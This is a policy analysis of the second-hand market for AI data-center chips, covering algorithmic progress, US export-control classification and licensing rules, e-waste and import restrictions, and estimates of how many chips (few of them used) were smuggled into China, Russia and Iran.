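Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, so a fixed stock of chips can train better models over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress both as a fall in the computing needed to reach a given capability and as a rise in the capability that a given amount of computing can produce. The fall in required computing is more useful for the worry about actors reaching a fixed capability, because it shows how quickly a small cluster can do what once needed a large one.

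Estimates of the rate vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3 times per year, based on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that found a gain of about 22,000 times over a decade, or 2.7 times per year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates about 3,360 times over the same period, or 2.25 times per year. It also finds that the gains depend on scale, and that for tiny runs of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the improvement over the decade may have been only 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware. The runs in the table above are at least a hundred million times larger, so the higher estimate is more relevant to them.

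There is a better reason to doubt that the trend will continue. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 72% of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* came from one change, the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer. Developers have already made that switch and can't make it again. The remaining improvements multiply to about 10 times over the decade, or 1.25 times per year. Here is what each rate would mean for the 9,600 A100s and a model as capable as GPT-4, three years after its release:

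| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 9,600 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7 days |
| 2.25 times | 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 17 days |
| 1.25 times | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 100 days |

The lowest rate looks too pessimistic. Scher and colleagues class DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B as near-frontier models in 2025. Both used a quarter or less of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. At 1.25 times per year, the computing required would have fallen by less than half in that time. That rate also covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, so it misses improvements in later stages. But some of the newer models' efficiency may come from learning from the outputs of larger models, which an isolated outsider might not have.

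Progress in algorithms also limits how long a run is worth continuing, since a developer who waits can start with better methods. Epoch AI has modeled this tradeoff for the industry. In the simplest version, an owner has a fixed set of chips and wants the best possible model by a deadline. Assume that methods improve threefold each year and that a run keeps the methods it started with. A run of *D* years then produces a result proportional to *D* × 3<sup>−*D*</sup>, which is highest when *D* is 1/ln 3, or about 11 months. The 190-day run is well within that limit, and slower progress would justify even longer runs.

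### The receding frontier

Frontier developers also benefit from better algorithms, and they keep adding chips. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that, if this growth continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much computing as they used when the report was published.

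If outsiders and frontier developers have equally good algorithms, the comparison depends only on how much computing each uses. A 190-day run on the 9,600 A100s would use about 4% as much computing as Grok 4. If the computing used in the largest training run then grew fivefold per year for three years, the same A100 run would use about 0.03% as much as the largest one. If algorithms improved threefold per year over the same period, the old cluster's computing would become 27 times as effective.

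The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100e, roughly 500 times that of the A100 cluster. At the same utilization, it could complete a GPT-4-sized run in about nine hours. Outsiders could not easily close this gap by collecting more retired chips. Over the long run, the computing power of chips reaching retirement will probably grow no faster than that of new chips sold, which grows about 2.5 times per year, half the rate of frontier runs so far.

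These comparisons assume that frontier developers can keep growing, which a compute cap would be meant to prevent. If capped states froze their computing near 2026 levels, a few thousand A100s would still be far too few to compete, but the gap would no longer widen fivefold every year. Under a limit as low as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per training run, the old cluster would pass the largest new run allowed inside the cap after ten days. Competition from retired chips is therefore a serious concern mainly under a very strict limit on training. Access to a fixed dangerous capability is a concern even under a loose cap, because whether the chips can reach it doesn't depend on how far ahead anyone else is.

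## How do export rules treat a used chip?

US export rules treat a used AI chip the same as a new one of the same model, regardless of its age, condition or price. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, what a seller must do depends on five types of facts: the item's classification, its destination, its end user, its end use, and the seller's own conduct, such as financing someone else's weapons program. PocketLaw's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* reproduces this list.

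A new rule can change a chip's status, though. Nvidia designed the A800, an A100 with slower links to other chips, to stay just outside the first controls on sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) then rewrote the test to leave out link speed, effective November 17, 2023. A Chinese company that bought A800s lawfully before that date now needs a US license to sell them to another company in China, although the bureau would struggle to detect such a sale.

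### The performance test

Entry 3A090 on the US control list covers chips. Entry 4A090 covers the boards and computers that contain them, so a server's classification depends on the chips inside it. Both entries rely on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The TPP calculation uses the chip's peak speed for dense computation, in whichever number format gives the highest result. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. These are design speeds, so a worn A100 that runs slowly has the same TPP as a new one.

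The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a designer could avoid the TPP limit by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones.

A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Somewhat weaker chips fall under 3A090.b if their TPP is 2,400 to 4,800 and their density is 1.6 to 5.92, or if their TPP is at least 1,600 and their density is 3.2 to 5.92.

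| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 3A991 |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | no figure | 3A090.a |

The A100 is only 4% above the 4,800 line, so disabling 5% of the chip would reduce its TPP to about 4,740 and its density to about 5.7. That would move it from 3A090.a to 3A090.b, and a reseller would still need a license to export it to China. To leave both categories, the A100 would have to lose more than half its speed.

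The V100 is outside both parts of 3A090, but it is still on the control list. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, a summary of the 2022 rules, describes an entry with lower thresholds, 3A991.p, for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or exchange at least 150 gigabytes per second with other chips. A V100 easily exceeds both thresholds. A seller needs a license to send one to Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Russia or Belarus, but generally not to an ordinary company in China.

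Supplying some Chinese buyers still requires a license. These buyers include military users and companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. Another restriction covers supercomputers, which the EAR define as systems that fit within a limited space and reach at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit. About 12,800 V100s would reach that level. The 2023 rule extended this restriction from China and Macau to every country in Country Group D:5, the embargoed countries at the core of the US list.

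### Where a used chip may go

Before November 2026, sellers needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). An interim rule that took effect on November 19 raised the number to about 45. The table combines that rule with the review policies in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A "presumption of denial" means BIS expects to refuse the license.

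| Destination | A100 or H100 | V100 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan and most other allies | usually no license | no license |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | license, case by case; buyers with a US parent exempt | no license |
| United Arab Emirates | license, presumption of approval; some approved buyers exempt | no license |
| China, shipped from the US | license, case by case under strict conditions | usually no license |
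| China, shipped from another country | license, presumption of denial | usually no license |
| Iran, North Korea | license, presumption of denial | license |

These categories reflect US security concerns and would be a poor fit for a compute cap. An American refurbisher can usually send thousands of used A100s to Germany without asking permission, and current law would still allow this if Germany stayed outside the cap.

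### One server, three sales

If an American cloud company sells a retired server with eight A100s to a refurbisher in Texas, nobody needs an export license, because the server has not left the country. The company would break the law only if it knew that an unlawful export was about to follow.

The refurbisher then sells the server to a data center company in Malaysia. Until November 2026, the refurbisher needed a license only if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country. Now it needs one unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS decides case by case and considers how well Malaysia enforces its own export controls, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the refurbisher ships without a required license, it is liable as the exporter.

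A supplier that uses the exemption for American buyers has to report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report includes the buyer's ultimate parent, any other end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity.

The exemption covers the buyer and does not transfer with the chips. An American cloud company can bring A100s into its own Malaysian data center without a license. If it later retires them and sells them to a Malaysian firm, it needs a license even though the chips never leave Malaysia. This requirement closes an otherwise easy route for used chips, but only in the five countries on the new list.

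Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required permits for American AI chips that enter or leave the country, according to Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. Exporters must notify the trade ministry at least 30 days before shipping and report any reasonable suspicion of misuse, according to The Japan Times' *Malaysia controls AI chip exports as U.S. targets China smuggling* (2025).

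In the third sale, the Malaysian company sends the server to China. This is a reexport, so the company needs a U.S. license even if no American takes part, and BIS will presumably refuse it. If the company ships anyway, it is liable, and so are the buyer, the freight company and the lender if they knew about the violation. The Texas refurbisher is liable if it knew where the server was going when it sold it. The cloud company probably isn't liable unless it knew of the plan from the start.

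US jurisdiction over an American product continues after export, and a separate rule extends it to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and sold directly to Malaysia is covered even if it has never been in the United States. According to National Law Review, it remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server.

That separate rule covers chips in entry 3A090. A V100 made in Taiwan might fall outside US law once it is abroad, depending on where it has been, its American content and who is buying it.

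### Knowledge and chips with a bad history

Exporting a chip without a required license can lead to a civil penalty even if the exporter made an honest mistake. But the case against an upstream seller, or against people who handle the chip later, usually depends on what they knew.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and investigators can infer that awareness when a seller ignores known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells companies in its guidance not to discourage customers from discussing the final user or destination. A policy of avoiding such information would not protect a company, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

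This matters a lot in the used market, where the original owner can honestly lose track of a server. But a reseller should ask more questions before shipping hundreds of A100s to a new company that won't name its data center. Even then, an enforcement agency may struggle to prove years later what the seller knew.

The EAR also restrict what anyone may do with a chip after an unlawful export. Section 764.2(e) bars people from buying, selling, storing, using, lending, transporting, financing or servicing an item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, a Bureau of Industry and Security section about goods in Libya, confirms that this applies to third parties outside the United States.

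Reselling a smuggled A100, even many times, does not make it lawful. A repair shop in Singapore that knowingly fixes one can violate US law, and so can a Chinese data center that knowingly buys one from a local dealer. The statute that prohibits this, reproduced in vLex's *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*, exempts people who obtain valid authorization. An innocent buyer who discovers the chip's history would need that authorization to keep using it.

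The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a server with eight A100s worth $8,000 each, twice the chips' value is $128,000, so the $300,000 maximum would apply. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. These penalties could easily deter an American refurbisher, but a small broker abroad with few assets in the United States and no plans to travel there has less reason to worry.

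### Repairs and replacement parts

A Chinese company that bought A100s lawfully before the 2022 controls may need a spare when one breaks. The EAR have an exception for this, License Exception RPL, which covers servicing and replacement parts. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists it as one of only three exceptions that remained available for the newly controlled chips.

The conditions on exporting replacement parts and equipment make this a poor way to dispose of a retired fleet. A supplier may replace parts only one for one, in equipment that reached its owner lawfully, and may not build up a stock of spares abroad. When someone replaces a whole defective item, the old one must be destroyed or returned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) also notes that replacement parts may not go to Country Group E:1, the countries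 the US government considers supporters of terrorism.

In principle, a used A100 could keep an old Chinese server running under this exception without adding to the number of chips in China. It could not lawfully be used to repair a smuggled server. The November 2026 rule limits exceptions further, and its controls on data centers allow no exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise.

### Selling used chips directly to China

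In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 as an example. The A100 and H100 also qualify, but the B200 exceeds both limits.

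The change applies only to exports from the United States. Reexports to China from other countries, and transfers within China, still face a presumption of denial. An A100 in Texas therefore has a better chance of reaching China legally than an identical one in Malaysia. BIS can have a US laboratory test the Texas chip before it ships, but cannot easily do that with the one in Malaysia.

The policy does not exclude used chips, but BIS seems to have written it with manufacturers in mind. The applicant must state how many units of the model have gone to commercial customers in the United States, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped for U.S. use. A refurbisher would have to get those numbers from Nvidia. The applicant must also show that exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. The capacity condition makes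 little sense for an A100 made in 2021.

Two other conditions would work better for used hardware. An independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Testing costs money, but refurbishers already test chips before selling them.

The policy has not produced a steady trade even in new chips. Nvidia said it has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported in December 2026. A large lawful trade in used H100s therefore looks unlikely for now, although BIS could approve one under the rules.

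### Chinese firms outside China

Companies can use chips in data centers outside their home countries. Since November 2023, companies with Chinese parents have needed licenses to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the broader AI Diffusion framework in May 2025, some exporters began to doubt that this requirement still applied. According to Quartz (2026), the issue was whether Chinese AI companies were getting Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

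On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the license requirement remained in force. It applies equally to parent companies in Macau and the other D:5 countries.

The same guidance contains one of the few official statements about getting rid of old chips. It allows genuine data center operators who otherwise comply with the EAR to continue to use, store, service and dispose of their hardware "until further notice". It does not define disposal. The term surely covers scrapping a chip, but an operator would be unwise to assume that it also covers a sale to another Chinese-owned company, because that would be a new transfer and would need its own license.

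The interim rule of November 2026 goes further by restricting what a data center may do with chips it already has. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with parents in Macau or a D:5 country. That threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also equals roughly 2,400 A100s, so the 9,600 A100s that a reseller offered on eBay have about four times the threshold's TPP.

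A single used server can still require a license under this rule, because the threshold is based on the computing power the data center provides to these companies, not the size of the shipment. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between sites that share their work. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a foreign data center won't give the supplier enough information about its customers.

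The rule can also apply to chips that nobody has sold. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer, and anyone who possesses the hardware is responsible for getting authorization. That includes an operator that bought its A100s second-hand and had no part in importing them. A supplier that sells without a license must warn the buyer about this requirement. Operators that already rent large amounts of computing power to companies covered by the rule have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license if they want to continue.

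WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside the EAR, since the provider did not send the customer any hardware, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its powers, but Congress has not passed it. The objection is serious where BIS tries to license the rental service itself, but much weaker for an ordinary resale, because the law already covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods.

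The rule may also bring more chips to the second-hand market. Mint reports that some owners are now trying to sell hardware they bought to serve Chinese customers.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon put some limits into law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese AI firms remotely accessing advanced chips in overseas data centers. The White House added provisions on this subject, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, but the administration had not endorsed the bill as of November 2026.

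The bill had not become law in early December 2026. Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders, and then Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defense bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so this one looks likely to become law. The defense bill also contains the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to be trackable.

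The act would probably do little about the chips owners are retiring now, since A100s and H100s are less powerful than Blackwell chips. The 18-month minimum is also short compared with the life of a data-center chip. If the ban started at the end of 2026 and nobody extended it, it would expire in mid-2028. A B200 bought in 2025 and kept for six years would reach the used market in 2031, and whether it could go to China would depend on BIS policy at that time.

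### When is an old chip waste?

A used chip can also be subject to waste rules. The Basel Convention, a treaty on the international movement of waste, defines waste as objects that their owner disposes of, intends to dispose of or is legally required to dispose of. Since January 2025, its controls have covered all electronic waste, hazardous or not. An exporter generally needs the importing country's consent before shipping such waste.

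A working A100 sold for further use is not normally waste. The convention's non-binding technical guidelines call for evidence that used equipment works, that someone will reuse it and that the packaging protects it in transit. A refurbished server with test results and a buyer should pass, but a crate of untested boards might not, even if most of them work. Equipment shipped abroad for repair is harder to classify, and countries disagree about how to treat it.

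The difference is especially important for American sellers. The United States signed the Basel Convention but never ratified it, and members generally may not trade waste covered by the convention with non-members without a separate agreement. If customs officers in Malaysia classify an American shipment as electronic waste, they can refuse it. If they accept it as used equipment, the Basel rules do not apply, but Malaysia's chip permits still do.

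The definition could also complicate a compute cap. If a treaty required a state to dispose of its surplus chips, that requirement might make even working chips count as waste. This could help prevent their export, but it could also slow shipments to an approved recycling plant abroad.

Several countries restrict imports of used electronics, even working ones. China bans imports of solid waste and keeps a separate catalog of used machinery and electronics that are also banned. The catalog lists goods by customs code and includes some types of computer, so a used server could be barred even if BIS had granted an export license. A loose chip or board may fall under a different code.

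India's Foreign Trade Policy of 2023 requires government authorization for second-hand desktop and laptop computers and restricts electronics covered by the country's compulsory registration scheme. Refurbished spare parts for capital goods can enter more freely if an engineer certifies that they have at least 80% of their working life left. That certificate could be hard to get for an A100 that has run for six years, because nobody has established how long the chip will last.

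Vietnam's written rules are stricter. Decree 69 of 2018 bans imports of used information technology products on a government list, with limited exceptions. A Vietnamese company might therefore be allowed to buy new AI chips but not to import cheaper used ones.

These import rules protect domestic industries and keep out electronic waste, and the importing government can change them whenever it wants. A government that stayed outside a compute cap and wanted more computing power would have little reason to keep banning imports of AI chips that still work.

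## How many chips have reached restricted countries, and how many were second-hand?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China, according to an April 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. That would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. No published estimate separates used chips from new ones. The chip models involved and the largest alleged cases suggest that used chips made up only a few percent of the total.

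### Two ways of counting

A smuggled chip has to leave lawful trade somewhere and find a user in China, so Epoch AI estimates the flow from both ends.

It first totals the cases of diverted or missing chips that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It then lowers that total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, and raises the result to allow for undetected smuggling.

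A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on the last step. If the two largest cases count at the middle of Epoch AI's ranges and the others count in full, the total is about 190,000 H100e. The median assumptions are that 80% of the reporting is accurate and that investigators and journalists detected 25% of all smuggling:

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The estimate would be 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10% and 190,000 with a rate of 80%. Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The ends of that interval are close to the first two estimates, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

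Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on its estimates for tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but there are also reasons to expect a low rate. BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Investigations also take years, so some shipments from 2025 may not have been discovered yet.

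The second method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, so it scales up the result to include the rest. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

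Second-hand trade could inflate the dealer count. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese customers lawfully bought about 198,000 A100s before the controls of October 2022. If a dealer sells one of those chips today, it looks just like a smuggled A100, and a chip sold twice could be counted twice.

The final estimate averages the two methods, giving more weight to the first. Both methods draw on some of the same cases, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging also narrows the interval. If both methods are wrong in the same direction, the true number could easily fall outside the published range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

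### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, they gave even odds that the number for 2024 would exceed 12,500. They raised their estimate after six news outlets reported large-scale smuggling.

A search of three Chinese online marketplaces also found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. The paper calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could be advertising the same chips, or chips they do not have yet. The paper nevertheless says the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, a stronger claim than its own range supports.

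ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. The table gives the medians Epoch AI reports, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | no figure | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | no figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
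| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | no figure | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | no figure | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| H100e, total | no figure | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its count of dealers on the CNAS paper. Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about the mix of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, although Grunewald and Fist assume about a third were A100s. Correcting for that would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half the chips were B200s or B300s, a larger share than in ChinaTalk's model.

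One new case can change these results a lot. Adding the Supermicro charges, which US prosecutors announced in March 2026, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk also gives a lower share for smuggled chips. It estimates that about 1.8 million H100e are in China, including chips made by Chinese companies, so the 452,000 smuggled H100e would be about a quarter of that total. Chinese companies rent roughly another million H100e abroad.

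### New servers in the largest cases

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the H100e in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and both mainly concern new hardware.

In the larger case, US prosecutors allege that a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro and others diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The cofounder has pleaded not guilty, and the company was not a defendant as of May 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The indictment explicitly says that servers worth $510 million, about a fifth of the total, reached China. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, because other passages suggest that most of the servers went there.

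The servers allegedly came from the manufacturer, so they were not retired stock. Epoch AI also estimates that half of the chips were B200s, hardly any of which could have completed a normal working life by the end of 2025.

The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as an allegation and assumes that about 80% were B200s. An inventory gap is weak evidence of where the chips went, and the simulation allows that none of them may have reached China.

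In November 2026, the US Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. Nvidia had put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025, but The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. If investigators find all 50,000 chips outside China, Epoch AI's list will shrink by about 40%.

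### Is a smuggled A100 a used chip?

The A100s that reached restricted countries may have been second-hand, since Nvidia first shipped the chip in 2020 and many owners had replaced theirs by 2024. But they could also have been a distributor's unsold stock, and none of the cases on record includes the chips' history.

The Janford case is the clearest example. According to a November 2025 indictment, four people used a Florida company called Janford Realtor to send 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that one of the accused owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips and allegedly supplied some of the hardware. An authorized distributor seems more likely to have sold unused stock than chips from a dismantled data center. Law enforcement stopped two later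 shipments of newer chips, H100s and H200s.

A100s are almost absent from the other known cases. Epoch AI's list includes only 466 A100s, or 0.3% of the chips, and 400 of those are from Janford. The models use a much larger share. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, which would leave about 29,000 A100s. Grunewald and Fist assume about 67%, which would leave about 45,000. Small sales are less likely than large ones to lead to an indictment, so the models may be closer to the truth than the list.

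Even 45,000 A100s would add little computing power, about 14,000 H100e (29,000 would add about 9,000). If all of them had been second-hand, they would make up 6% of Epoch AI's total for 2024 or 14% of the CNAS total. Their share of the total through 2025 would be much smaller, because smugglers then turned to the newest chips.

Some of the smuggled H100s could also have been second-hand, but most H100s were less than two years old in 2024, and buyers had little reason to settle for worn ones. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. It therefore seems reasonable to guess that second-hand chips made up a few percent of smuggled computing power through 2025, and more than 10% would be surprising.

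That share is probably low because few H100s had been retired by 2025, so few were for sale second-hand. We can't infer from these years what buyers would do if millions came onto the market.

### Chinese purchasing records

Chinese public bodies still buy old models. The research nonprofit C4ADS studied procurement documents from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million (*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, 2026). One example is the purchase of four A100s for a state telecommunications institute. The average price was about $30,000 per chip, several times what dealers elsewhere ask for a used A100. This suggests that many of the 56 were newer models or that the buyers paid a large premium.

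C4ADS (2026), a full report from September, uses trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, which is surely right because it counted only chips that the documents named. The findings are good evidence that the trade continued, but they are weak evidence of its size and don't show how old the chips were.

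*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), written for the data company WireScreen, examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and finds a similar pattern. The records include notices for A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s from years after the first controls. WireScreen also reports that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026. WireScreen benefits from concern about smuggling because it sells this kind of data to companies that need to screen their customers.

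The A800s are more informative than the A100s. Nvidia made the A800 for the Chinese market and, by ChinaTalk's estimate, sold about 121,000 there before the rules of late 2023 ended lawful sales. C4ADS found that Shanghai Maritime University was still seeking two of them at least a year and a half later. Any seller would probably have found them inside China, in a dealer's old stock or someone else's data center, so chips like these can be second-hand without having been smuggled.

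### Repair and reuse inside China

The best direct evidence of second-hand use is the DigiTimes report, relayed by Tom's Hardware, that Chinese firms were rebuilding used A100s and H100s. Demand for these chips surged in 2025 after Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US rules. The report gives no number of chips, so it establishes that the practice exists but not how common it is.

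Repairs are better documented. According to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, around a dozen Chinese companies repair advanced Nvidia chips. One in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 a month and tests them in a room that holds 256 servers, and another can repair up to 200. Both mainly repair H100s, along with A100s and other models. The Shenzhen company charges $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, which makes repair worthwhile even for an A100 that would sell for $7,000.

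At full capacity, the two companies would repair 500 and 200 chips a month, or 8,400 a year in total. Industry sources told Reuters that a chip usually runs for two to five years before it needs repair. If so, the two companies could maintain roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips. Other repair firms would add to that number, but the monthly figures are maximums, and both companies have a reason to overstate them to attract customers.

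A repaired chip is not necessarily second-hand, since an H100 that entered China new in 2023 and went to a repair shop in 2025 may still belong to its first owner. Nvidia cannot legally service restricted chips in China, but thousands of paid repairs a year suggest that owners can keep them running without its support, at least in servers small enough for a local engineer to fix. A company spokesperson told Reuters the opposite, that using the chips without Nvidia's support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". Outsiders who bought retired chips might also be able to keep them running through local repairs.

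Resale between Chinese data centers is harder to document. Chinese law allows people to buy, sell and repair these chips, although US law may still prohibit the sale. A data center in Beijing can sell its old A100s to one in Kunming without hiding the deal from local authorities, and the sale would not appear in any export record. Such sales probably happen, since China has a lawful stock of A100s and A800s and there is demand for rebuilt boards, but no public count seems to exist.

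### Russia and Iran

The largest reported flow of AI chips to Russia went through an Indian pharmaceutical company. According to Grunewald and Fist, Bloomberg reported that nearly 9,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia this way within six months. That is about $33,000 per chip, which looks more like the price of new H100-class hardware than of used A100s. If all the chips were equivalent to H100s, they would equal about 1.4% of Epoch AI's median estimate for China.

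The evidence about Russian weapons that is sometimes cited in this discussion concerns products other than AI chips. A Ukrainian government agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them from the United States. Gerut explains that the chips found in Russian missiles are ordinary ones of the kind also used in cars and appliances.

Gerut names Iran among the countries that US controls target but describes no case of AI chips reaching it. This is weak evidence that none have, because investigators concentrate on China and a few hundred used A100s could reach Iran without drawing the attention that a multibillion-dollar server order does.

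### Nvidia's response

In May 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Fortune reported. The company has since softened that claim. According to the Spanish-language site Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that authorities and the media had found only a negligible amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already has.

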